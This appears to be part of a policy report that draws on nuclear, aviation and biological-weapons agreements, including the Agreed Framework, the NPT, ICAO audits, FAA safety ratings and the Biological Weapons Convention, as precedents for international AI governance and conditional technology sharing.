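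China later agreed to sell more reactors to Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, without seeking a similar exemption. Competition between suppliers also affects treaty members. Egypt is buying reactors from Russia and has not accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. If the United States made the protocol a condition of its own sales, Egypt could still buy from Russia.

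### A direct deal with North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and the following year it threatened to leave. In 1994 it removed fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. The United States considered a military attack, but the two governments negotiated the Agreed Framework and signed it on 21 October 1994.

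| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| North Korea would freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and stop building two larger reactors | It did so for eight years, under IAEA monitoring |
| North Korea would store its used reactor fuel safely and later send it abroad | Workers sealed the fuel in canisters, but it never left |
| North Korea would comply fully with its safeguards agreement before key parts for new reactors arrived | The project never reached that stage |
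| The United States would arrange two new reactors, with a target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002 and finished neither reactor |
| The United States would arrange 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready | Shipments arrived, often late, until late 2002 |
| Both governments would move towards normal relations | The United States eased some sanctions, but the two never established diplomatic relations |

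The new reactors would have used ordinary water for cooling. Making bomb material secretly is harder in such reactors than in the ones North Korea was giving up, and they need enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to import. South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of the expected $4.6 billion cost.

The framework avoided one weakness of the Baruch Plan by dividing the exchange into steps. North Korea received oil while it kept the freeze, and the United States could stop the shipments if North Korea broke it. North Korea also had to satisfy inspectors before it received the parts that would make the new reactors work. But the largest reward was due at the end, and it depended on years of support from governments and legislatures. Republicans won control of the US Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and many of them opposed the deal.

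North Korea, meanwhile, was secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, with help from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Inspectors monitored the frozen plutonium sites but could not search the rest of the country. In October 2002 American officials confronted the North Koreans about the programme and reported that the North Koreans had admitted to it, which North Korea later denied.

The United States and its partners stopped the oil that winter. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

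Critics of the framework point to North Korea's secret enrichment programme, while its defenders point to delays to the promised reactors and the slow improvement in relations. Both complaints have some basis. The freeze still achieved a good deal, because North Korea separated no plutonium from the stored fuel for eight years and never completed its larger reactors.

The penalty for cheating, however, made the immediate danger worse. North Korea's enrichment programme was probably years from producing a bomb, but its stored fuel could provide plutonium within months. Once the oil stopped, North Korea had little reason to leave that fuel alone. A real supplier might do better with smaller penalties that leave the most important restraints in place than with the permanent breakdown in Stafford and Trager's model.

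### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear inspectors can measure the material they are trying to control. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30. It should have 90 kilograms left. If inspectors find only 82, 8 kilograms are missing, which is the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Measurement errors complicate this at large plants.

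Copying a model's weights, by contrast, leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. They could count AI chips, but could not learn from the count what the chips had computed. Zaidi and Dafoe add that states can detect nuclear tests and missile deployments without each other's help. Nuclear supply chains also seem easier to control without disrupting much other industry.

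Hatz points out that AI has no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade" material. Uranium for most power reactors is enriched to about 3 to 5% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, compared with about 90% for a typical weapon. The same machines can produce both, but inspectors can measure the enrichment level. Nobody has a comparably reliable test of whether an advanced AI model is safe.

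Hatz suggests "if-then commitments" as a partial solution. Developers would agree in advance on which capabilities are dangerous, and could continue their work until tests found one. States would have to agree on the tests and trust the results.

Nuclear weapons and AI may also differ in their military value. A state that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains much less from building more bombs, which makes it easier to accept a limit. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further progress in AI would stop being strategically useful. A state that is ahead in AI would therefore have more reason to fear sharing its technology, and a state that is behind would have more reason to fear stopping.

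AI is also far more useful to the civilian economy than nuclear technology was in the 1940s. Access to it is therefore a more attractive reward, but limiting it means giving up more economic benefit. Private companies own most of the technology, whereas governments controlled early nuclear research and could decide for themselves what to share.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer precedent for a deal between AI suppliers and their customers than for one between the United States and China. Under the treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers could keep their weapons, while all other states were to forgo them. The Baruch Plan was meant to end the arms race between the two leading rivals, and it failed less than 18 months after the bombing of Hiroshima had demonstrated the technology's destructive power.

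## Did sharing civilian nuclear technology spread nuclear weapons?

The offer of civilian nuclear technology can persuade a state to renounce nuclear weapons, but the technology can also help that state build them. Researchers have tried to measure this danger by comparing states that received assistance with those that did not. There is fairly good evidence that help with bomb designs, uranium enrichment or plutonium reprocessing made weapons more likely, although it comes from very few countries. The evidence on ordinary assistance, such as power reactors and training, is mixed.

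*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) sets out the usual reasons for concern. An energy programme trains scientists and produces plutonium, which makes a bomb cheaper to develop. It may create an organisation that lobbies for a bomb to increase its budget. It also gives a government a peaceful excuse for buying equipment it wants for weapons.

### The selection problem

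A government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for nuclear assistance. So if recipients later start more weapons programmes than other states, the assistance may have caused this, or the recipients may have wanted weapons all along.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 100 states want nuclear weapons. Each of the 20 has a 40% chance of starting a weapons programme, with or without assistance, and the other 80 never start one. If 15 of the 20 receive assistance, along with 20 of the 80, we would expect 6 of the 35 recipients to start a programme (17%), but only 2 of the 65 other states (3%). Assistance would seem to make a programme more than five times as likely, even though it had no effect.

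Selection can also make a treaty look effective when it has not changed any government's behaviour. Suppose all 80 uninterested states join, along with 5 of the 20 that want weapons. About 2 of the 85 members will then start a programme, compared with 6 of the 15 outsiders.

Suppliers also choose whom to help. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that strategic interests explained them much better than concern about the spread of weapons. An ally in a dangerous region might therefore receive more help and also have more reason to want a bomb. But a cautious supplier might turn away suspicious customers, which would make assistance look safer than it is.

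Researchers can control for differences they can measure, such as wealth, industry and military disputes, but not for a government's secret intentions. They also have few cases. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* notes that a finding can change when researchers reclassify a few events or revise the dates of a secret programme.

### Civilian cooperation agreements

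*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) finds that even training scientists or supplying research and power reactors made states more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to acquire them. According to the article's summary on the Belfer Center's website, "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

Fuhrmann's data begin in 1945 and include 2,470 cases of assistance, nearly all between two states. He measures assistance by the number of agreements a country has signed so far, excluding those on nuclear safety. In his account, the effect of assistance also depends on the threats a country faces, since a government with dangerous enemies has more reason to put its nuclear knowledge to military use.

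To deal with selection, Fuhrmann follows each country only until it starts a weapons programme, so he doesn't count later assistance as a cause. But a government could have signed agreements while privately planning a programme.

The main weakness of counting agreements is that an agreement may lead to very little. Miller notes that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. The count also gives a small exchange of scientists the same weight as a reactor, and it makes no allowance for the benefits of an agreement fading over time.

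Four scholars responded to Fuhrmann (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had already found in his own data that states that had received foreign help building a reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons (*Importing the Bomb*, 2009). This result was statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance) in only some versions of his analysis. Kroenig suggests that the Non-Proliferation Treaty might explain it, because some states may have been willing to give up weapons in exchange for help with nuclear research and energy.

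### Help with bomb material and designs

Kroenig mainly studies what he calls sensitive assistance, which means helping a state design or build a nuclear weapon, giving it a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helping it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. He does not count reactors, uranium mining or scientific exchanges.

In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. Over the next seven years, France built Israel a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, trained its scientists and gave it a weapon design. Israel had assembled its first bomb by 1967.

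Kroenig analyses 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. Twelve received sensitive assistance, and three of those had acquired nuclear weapons by 2000: China, Israel and Pakistan. North Korea, another recipient, acquired them later. After allowing for differences in wealth, industry, rivals, alliances, political system and trade, he estimates that sensitive assistance made a state about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year. His figures, however, are consistent with anything from about 2 to 28 times.

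He tries to deal with selection in two ways. First, he looks only at the 18 countries with weapons programmes, all of which presumably had some interest in a bomb. Among them, sensitive assistance made success about four times as likely. Second, he uses matching to compare recipients with non-recipients that were similar in wealth, security and other measured respects. The effect is larger in this analysis, at about 13 times, based on 280 observations in 48 countries.

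Neither method can measure how badly each government wanted a bomb. In separate research, Kroenig found that suppliers were more likely to give sensitive assistance to states that shared an enemy with them. Those states may have been unusually determined to get a bomb, and might have succeeded without help.

The estimate also depends on three successes. It remains statistically significant if any one of them is removed, but not if any two are. Still, it is more believable than a similar correlation for ordinary aid, because a supplier that provides a reprocessing plant and a bomb design has done some of the hardest parts of building a weapon.

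These transfers are a poor guide to what happens under a technology-sharing agreement, because many suppliers wanted to strengthen the recipient. The Soviet Union, for example, helped China partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland, not in exchange for China giving up weapons.

### The IAEA's technical projects

The IAEA provides its own assistance to states through the Technical Cooperation programme. In 1977 it decided to stop helping with enrichment and reprocessing, so its later projects are a better test of whether ordinary assistance spreads nuclear weapons.

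Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied these projects in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), which Miller cites as part of the evidence that nuclear assistance raises the risk of proliferation. For each year from 1972 to 2000, they counted each country's projects involving uranium mining, fuel production or reactors, and tested whether that number was related to having an active weapons programme.

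A country with the average number of these projects, 0.7, had a predicted 0.14% chance of having a weapons programme in a given year. For a country with 4.1 projects, the chance was 0.75%, more than five times as high but still very low. The difference could be larger for a state that already causes concern. With the other variables set to match Iran in 2000, the same increase in projects raised the predicted probability by 12 percentage points.

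Some governments may like nuclear technology of every kind. Brown and Kaplow control for this with each country's other agency projects, such as those in medicine and farming, and whether it generated nuclear electricity. They still find the link with fuel and reactor projects.

They also check whether the projects or the weapons programmes came first. Countries with more of these projects in one year were more likely to start a weapons programme the next year, and there was weaker evidence of a link three years ahead. This suggests that some assistance encouraged new programmes. The three-year link disappeared for programmes already under way, so governments that already had weapons programmes may instead have asked for projects that were useful to them.

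The timing can't show whether sharing civilian technology spread weapons, because a government may begin collecting expertise years before it formally approves a weapons programme. Few states started weapons programmes after 1972, and most of the agency's projects were small, but small projects can still matter. A former inspector told Brown and Kaplow that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources developed with the agency's help.

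Brown and Kaplow also include Fuhrmann's and Kroenig's measures of assistance between states. Neither measure has a statistically significant effect once they account for the agency's projects. They caution that this does not fully test either theory, since their data start in 1972, after Soviet help to China and French help to Israel had ended.

Outsiders could not always judge how risky these projects were. The US government flagged 1,565 of them as possible proliferation risks between 1998 and 2006. Only 3% of these came with a description longer than a title.

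### How assistance can slow a weapons programme

Kroenig reports that Alexander Montgomery argued in 2005 that countries given nuclear equipment would still struggle to build a bomb without the practical knowledge that comes from long experience. Montgomery later wrote a chapter, "Stop Helping Me", on assistance that impedes nuclear programmes. Libya fits his 2005 argument, because it received enrichment technology and a weapon design from Pakistan but gave up its programme without building a bomb. Pakistan had help that Libya may have lacked, since Chinese technicians stayed there until its enrichment plant was working.

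Assistance can also make a state dependent on its supplier. Sweden started its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for making weapons. According to Miller, its reactors used heavy water from the United States, and military use would have violated the spirit of the two countries' agreement. Swedish officials then found that reactors using ordinary water and enriched uranium would be cheaper. But these reactors produced plutonium less suited to weapons, and the United States would supply the fuel and carry out inspections. The United States kept this fuel cheap to encourage other countries to make the same choice.

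Although Sweden had other reasons for giving up the idea of a bomb, its civilian nuclear programme made the decision easier. The programme was meant to bring a bomb closer, but it gave the United States a way to discourage Sweden from building one.

### Power reactors and outside pressure

To see whether Sweden was typical, Miller compares countries that had a power reactor operating or under construction with those that did not. The data cover 1954 to 2000, and the main outcome is whether a country started to pursue nuclear weapons.

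Countries with nuclear energy programmes had a 0.51% chance of starting a weapons programme each year, compared with 0.20% for other countries. But these rates are based on only about 4 starts among countries with energy programmes and 11 among the others. One of the 4 was Iran, which began its weapons programme after its reactor project had stalled during the war with Iraq.

Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes it easier for them to build a bomb. After allowing for this, Miller finds that an energy programme raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 40%, though this could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of Miller's nine main models, energy programmes were associated with a lower risk, but the effect was not statistically significant in any of them.

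Among countries that pursued nuclear weapons, 4 of 9 with nuclear energy programmes succeeded, compared with 3 of 8 without. If North Korea is counted as having an energy programme, because foreign builders briefly worked on its promised reactors, the figures become 5 of 10 and 2 of 7. With so few cases, a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

Miller argues that energy programmes make nuclear weapons technically easier to build but politically harder. Foreign intelligence agencies watch reactors and the companies that supply them. In 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries' weapons programmes, analysts underestimated the programme 15% of the time when the country had an energy programme and 52% of the time when it did not. Their assessments of countries with energy programmes were not much more accurate overall, however, because they overestimated those countries' weapons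 programmes far more often.

States with nuclear energy programmes are also easier to punish. While pursuing weapons, they faced American sanctions in 29% of years, compared with 9% for states without energy programmes. Taiwan shows why the threat of punishment could work. Most of the Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting said Taiwan had to accept American demands over its nuclear programme, because reactors would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

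Selection is a problem here too. Countries that choose nuclear power may have less interest in weapons for unmeasured reasons, or suppliers may refuse to build reactors for the most worrying customers. Miller finds little evidence that such refusals were common. The United States and others tried to stop Libya and Iran from getting power reactors, but succeeded only with Libya. Both countries had already started weapons programmes.

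A further objection is that studies counting only weapons or weapons programmes miss the danger from states that stop just short of a bomb. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and 15 of those had energy programmes. Some of these countries could build a bomb fairly quickly if they changed their minds.

Miller also suggests why energy programmes look safer than cooperation agreements or the agency's projects. Cutting off fuel for a country's power stations does much more harm than cancelling a training course, so a fuel supplier has more influence. By the same reasoning, an AI supplier would have more influence over a country whose hospitals depend on a model it hosts than over one whose engineers it teaches to train models.

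### Did the treaty restrain its members?

If the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept states from seeking weapons, this benefit could outweigh some extra danger from the technology its members received. Of 13 statistical studies CSIS discusses, six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire weapons, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Kroenig is among those who found a lower risk for members, but Brown and Kaplow found no significant effect.

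In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to account for selection. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that were similar in that likelihood and in other respects. According to CSIS, they estimated that members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members.

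This method works only if the measured characteristics capture how much each government wanted a bomb, which governments have good reason to hide. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that any missing factor would have to be very large to reverse their result. This strengthens the result but does not rule out such a factor.

A treaty may also restrain a government that did not choose to join it. If leaders with no interest in weapons ratify it and their successors want weapons, the successors have to either deceive inspectors or leave openly and alarm other countries. Only North Korea has withdrawn from the NPT, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Kaplow had earlier found a danger in the agency's fuel and reactor projects, but the subtitle of his 2022 book, *Signing Away the Bomb*, refers to the "surprising success" of the wider regime.

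Even if the treaty caused the whole difference that Fuhrmann and Lupu found, shared technology may explain only part of it. Members also accepted inspections, faced pressure from allies and risked sanctions if they cheated. Comparing members with non-members cannot separate these influences.

### Which kinds of sharing were dangerous?

| What suppliers shared | How it could help a weapons programme | Evidence of a link with weapons |
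|---|---|---|
| Bomb designs, enrichment and reprocessing | Provides a design or the means to make bomb material | Strong effect, but based on three successful recipients |
| Agency projects on uranium, fuel and reactors | Provides uranium, training and contacts | Positive from 1972 to 2000; the cause is uncertain |
| Power reactors | Produce plutonium and train staff | No clear effect after allowing for wealth and industry |
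| Civilian agreements of all kinds | Varies from one agreement to another | Positive in Fuhrmann's data, but not significant in Brown and Kaplow's |

The distinction between sensitive and ordinary assistance is therefore useful, but ordinary assistance can also do harm. Energy programmes gave South Africa, India and Pakistan a justification for building plants that later made material for their bombs. But Israel and North Korea built their first bombs without a working nuclear power programme, so refusing to supply power reactors would not reliably have prevented weapons.

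None of the measures in these studies separates assistance with enforceable conditions from assistance without them. Fuhrmann counts agreements, Kroenig records whether a state ever received sensitive help, and Miller checks whether a state has reactors. The evidence for conditions comes mainly from the histories of individual countries. Canada demanded that South Korea ratify the treaty and also threatened to withhold power reactors unless it gave up its plan for a reprocessing plant. South Korea later abandoned its weapons programme, partly because it feared losing nuclear supplies, though the United States was also threatening to withdraw its military protection.

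Conditions were much less effective when suppliers had other priorities. The United States did not threaten France with sanctions over its bomb. It imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but later waived them for geopolitical reasons. All three countries acquired nuclear weapons while they had energy programmes. Miller concludes that keeping civilian programmes separate from weapons depends heavily on a believable threat of costly sanctions. That threat is weaker when a customer can turn to another supplier. By 2017, American companies had won export orders for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide.

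## How does aviation tie access to safety?

Since the 1940s, governments have used their control over which airlines may fly to their countries to hold one another to common safety standards. An airline that wants to fly to the United States needs American permission, which no other country can give, whereas a nuclear customer that dislikes one supplier's conditions can often find another supplier. The reward is mainly access to foreign airports and passengers, so the system is not a technology-sharing agreement, although states have sometimes offered or withdrawn aviation technology as well.

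### The Chicago Convention

Fifty-two governments spent about a month negotiating the *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation* and signed it on 7 December 1944. It set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that now has 193 member states.

Article 1 of the Chicago Convention recognises each state's complete control over the airspace above its territory. Under Article 6, an airline needs a state's permission to run scheduled flights into or over that state. Governments usually give this permission through separate agreements with one another, so joining the convention does not entitle a country's airlines to any particular route.

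Members recognize each other's safety certificates. Suppose a Kenyan airline flies to Paris, with an aircraft certified as airworthy and a crew licensed by Kenya. Under Article 33, France has to accept those documents if Kenya's requirements are at least as strict as the international minimum. Without this rule, the airline might need separate approval for the same aircraft in every country it served. If Kenya's requirements fall below the minimum, France no longer has to accept the documents, and French officials can inspect them when the aircraft lands.

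ICAO sets the minimum safety standards. Under Article 37, members agree to make their rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO adopts standards on matters such as airworthiness, licences, air traffic control and accident investigation.

Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard, but the state must notify ICAO immediately, and ICAO then tells all the other members. The state can also lose some access to other countries. Under Articles 39 and 40, an aircraft that failed an airworthiness standard must carry a list of the failures with its certificate, and it may enter another country only with that country's permission.

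The convention covers only civil aircraft. It exempts military, customs and police aircraft, which probably made it easier for rival powers to join.

### Audits and assistance

ICAO has audited governments since 1999. Its auditors check whether a state has the laws, trained staff and procedures to supervise its own aviation industry; they do not inspect airlines. By January 2025, ICAO had audited 187 states, which together oversee 99% of international air traffic.

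Each state's score is the percentage of applicable audit questions that it answers satisfactorily. The average in the audits from 2022 to 2024 was 68.67%, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. States scored lowest on investigating accidents (56%) and on resolving safety problems they had already identified (57%). Every question counts equally, so two states with the same score may present very different dangers.

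These results are modest for a system with 80 years of practice and a strong incentive behind it. They are improving slowly, and the worldwide average was 69% in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*.

Auditors raise a "significant safety concern" when a state lets an airline or airport operate below the minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk. ICAO sends the technical details to all its members, and each government decides whether to restrict flights. A state can also receive a finding for ignoring a request for information. Governments can still sometimes delay checks, and ICAO postponed ten audits and follow-up checks at states' request between 2022 and 2024.

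States that fall short of safety standards can get help. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Kyrgyzstan, which ICAO audited in 2016. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States then trained Kyrgyz officials on site, while France, the United Kingdom and Singapore hosted donated courses. Kyrgyzstan went on to resolve its significant safety concern. Withholding such help, like withholding other safety know-how, is a poor incentive, but providing it makes the conditions fairer for states that could not meet them alone.

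### American ratings of foreign regulators

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own checks under a programme it set up in 1992. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* assesses a country's aviation regulator, not its individual airlines, against ICAO's standards instead of American ones. Countries that meet the standards are in Category 1, and those that do not are in Category 2.

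The FAA assessed Mexico's regulator between October 2020 and February 2021 and found several failures. On 25 May 2021 it moved Mexico to Category 2. According to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021), Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer scrutiny, but could not add new ones. American airlines had to stop selling tickets under their own names on Mexican-operated flights.

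Aeromexico could not fly its newly delivered aircraft to the United States, and Volaris had to put new routes on hold, according to Madry (2023). Foreign airlines were free to expand in the meantime. Argus Media calculates in *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023) that Mexican airlines' share of the market between the two countries fell from 32% before the downgrade to about 27% in the first half of 2023.

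The head of Mexico's air transport chamber put the airlines' losses at more than $1 billion. Mexico Business News' *Mexico's Category 2 Safety Rating Continues to Harm Aviation* gives an earlier estimate of about $460 million. Some of the damage may have come from the pandemic. Mexican airlines' share of international traffic fell from 31.8% in 2019 to 22.3% in early 2021, before the downgrade, and rose to 24.6% a year later.

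The FAA sent teams of experts to Mexico several times over the next two years and restored the country's Category 1 rating on 14 September 2023 (FAA, *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status*, 2023). Some problems remained. In June 2023, a week after the FAA finished an audit, Mexico's regulator announced that it would temporarily accept expired medical examinations from aviation workers.

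Thailand took almost ten years to regain the FAA's top safety rating, Category 1. The FAA downgraded the country in 2015, partly because its regulator had too few technical officers, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). A reassessment that began in November 2024 found 36 problems. Thailand resolved them and regained Category 1 on 22 April 2025, which the Thai regulator describes in *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (CAAT, 2025). South Korea and some other countries align their own policies with the American rating, according to The Pattaya News' *Thailands Aviation Safety Rating Upgraded to Category 1 by FAA* (2025), so a downgrade can also limit an airline's growth outside the United States.

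The United States loses little by making this threat, because American airlines may gain passengers when the FAA restricts a foreign competitor. That possible gain could also make foreign governments suspect protectionism, which is one reason to judge them by ICAO's standards. The threat works less well when a country with a small market makes it. Few large airlines would suffer much from losing access to Bangladesh, which was itself in Category 2 in April 2025.

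### Satellite navigation and Russian spare parts

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later, the Reagan administration promised civil aviation free use of the Global Positioning System (GPS), a military satellite network that the United States was still building. In 1994 the United States formally offered ICAO the civilian GPS signal without direct charges and promised at least six years' notice before ending the service.

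Countries did not have to accept any safety duties in return, so this was aid rather than a bargain. The United States also gave up little control. Its military kept control of the satellites, reserved a more accurate signal for itself, and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. As with hosted access to an AI model, users got the service without the means to reproduce it. The promise of notice gave them some protection against a sudden cut-off. But Russia maintained its own satellite network, and China and the European Union built theirs, partly to avoid depending on the American one.

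Western governments quickly cut off Russia's access to aviation technology after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States and the European Union banned exports of aircraft and parts to Russia, and Boeing and Airbus stopped providing parts and technical support. Russian airlines were flying several hundred jets that belonged to foreign leasing companies, many of them registered in Bermuda. Bermuda could no longer properly supervise the jets on its register, so it suspended their airworthiness certificates in March. Russia kept most of the leased jets and put them on its own register, although Article 18 of the Chicago Convention bars an aircraft from being validly registered in two states. The FAA moved Russia to Category 2 in April.

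The effect on safety is hard to measure. Russian airlines kept flying by taking parts from other aircraft and importing more through intermediaries in third countries. Press counts of technical failures rose in 2023, but they depend on which incidents become public. That September, a Ural Airlines Airbus with a hydraulic failure and little fuel left landed in a Siberian field, and everyone survived. Between the start of the sanctions and the end of 2024, no Russian airline had a fatal crash in an Airbus or Boeing passenger jet. This is weak reassurance, because fatal crashes are rare and poor maintenance may take years to cause one.

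The sanctions on Russia show two difficulties for an AI agreement. First, Russia kept the jets it already had, as a state could keep imported AI chips, and withholding technical support mainly endangered passengers. Second, Western governments imposed the sanctions because of a war, not because Russia had broken aviation rules. A state that depends on foreign AI might reasonably conclude that following the safety rules will not protect its access in an unrelated conflict.

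### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues propose a similar system for civilian AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies or models, if their laws and regulations met common standards. Certified countries would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries, much as under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement.

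To be certified, a country might have to license large data centres, companies that train large models, and the most powerful models. In 2023, Trager and colleagues suggested starting with data centres of more than 1,000 advanced chips and models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Regulators would adjust the training threshold as algorithms improved.

National regulators would inspect the companies, and the new organisation would check the regulators' work. This arrangement would keep more technical secrets within each country than international inspections on the nuclear model would. A small country without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies instead. The organisation, or a separate body, would also share safe AI technology and widen access to its benefits, but the main incentive would be trade.

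Trager and colleagues also suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. In most international agreements, governments have to find the political will to punish a violator, and each would prefer to leave this to the others. Under this rule, the punishment would already be in every member's domestic law, and a government that wanted to spare a violator would have to change the rules or risk its own certification. But if a very large market left, other countries might follow it.

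Trager and colleagues support the aviation model by noting that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Better aircraft and navigation also contributed, so the figures do not show how much the rules achieved. Another of their models is the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but nobody can easily tell whether money laundering fell.

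### Aircraft must land, but software need not

An aircraft has to land in the country it serves, where officials can check its documents and stop it from leaving. But people can use a foreign AI model over the internet without anything passing through customs. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. A government could still stop a large company from selling access to an uncertified model, because the company needs paying customers. It would have much more trouble stopping people from downloading an open-weight model, or finding out whether a foreign engineer had used one to design a car part.

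Refusing entry also protects a country less against unsafe AI than against unsafe aircraft. If France turns away an unsafe aircraft, that aircraft cannot crash in Paris. But even if France bans an unsafe AI model, someone abroad can still use it to attack French computers or to design a pathogen that later spreads to France.

The threat of exclusion would be weakest against the countries that matter most. A small country that sells four fifths of its AI products abroad would have a strong reason to seek certification, but one that sells four fifths at home could manage without it. A government that wants AI for its armed forces may not need foreign customers. Trager and colleagues leave military AI to separate agreements, just as the Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft, but civilian and military uses are harder to separate for general-purpose models.

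The great powers also have more in common in aviation than in AI. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed China in Category 1 in April 2025, despite China's rivalry with the United States. In AI, Trager and colleagues expect some governments to see monitoring as a chance to learn about their rivals' best companies. Even writing the standards could require knowledge of the latest training methods, which leading states will be reluctant to share.

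Aviation penalties also work slowly by the standards of AI. Mexico spent almost 28 months in Category 2, and its airlines kept their existing American flights throughout. If an AI agreement blocked a country's new services but allowed existing ones, a dangerous model could stay in use long after its developer had released a more powerful one. An AI certification body would therefore need a way to suspend individual models quickly while the country's regulator corrected its wider failings.

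## What happened when biological agreements promised sharing?

Biological agreements have promised technology, or products made with it, whereas aviation agreements mainly offer access to airports and passengers. The terms of these promises range from very vague to quite exact. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 contains a general duty to exchange technology. The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011 relies on contracts that state how much each company owes. The World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement of 2025 would extend such contracts to other diseases, but governments have not finished it yet.

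### A duty to share and a duty to refuse

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It came into force in 1975, and nearly every country has joined. Under Article III, members promise not to help anyone make such weapons. Under Article X, they agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, a phrase that also appears in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also promise to avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development.

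These duties conflict when an export has both peaceful and military uses. Suppose a laboratory wants to buy a large fermenter, a tank for growing microbes. It could use the tank to make a vaccine or to grow anthrax. If the supplier's government suspects the laboratory will grow anthrax, it will cite Article III and refuse the sale. The buyer's government will reply that Article X entitles it to the fermenter. The convention has no body to decide between them, and it does not specify how much exchange Article X requires.

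Such suspicions are sometimes justified. In the 1980s Iraq bought anthrax cultures from a collection in the United States, with the American government's approval, and used them in its weapons programme. At the time, Iraq had signed but not ratified the convention.

The Australia Group tries to prevent sales like this. Australia brought the first 15 countries together in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, and the members extended their controls to biology in the early 1990s. The group now consists of 42 countries and the European Union. They agree on lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment, and each government then decides for itself whether to license an export. If one member has refused a sale, the others agree to consult it before approving a similar one. This makes it harder for buyers to play suppliers off against each other, as they could in the nuclear trade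 of the 1970s.

Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and others have long objected that a group they do not belong to restricts trade with states that have already renounced biological weapons. As they see it, they kept their side of the bargain and did not receive what they were promised in return. Members of the group reply that they refuse very few sales. Neither side can easily prove its case, because governments seldom publish their refusals and Article X sets no level of trade to measure against.

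### The protocol that failed in 2001

The convention has no inspectors either. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol to add some checks. States would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, a new organisation would visit some of them, and a member that suspected another of cheating could request an investigation.

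Several developing countries wanted the protocol to strengthen Article X as well. They asked for an end to the Australia Group's restrictions on trade between members of the convention, or at least for a way to challenge refusals. The group's members would not let other states overrule them on dangerous exports. In March 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise that included technical cooperation programmes and consultations about exports but left the final decision with the exporting government.

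That July the United States announced that it could not support the text, even with changes. It objected mainly that the visits would not catch cheats and could expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Wasil and colleagues also cite the concern about proprietary information. American officials added that the protocol could weaken export controls. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed.

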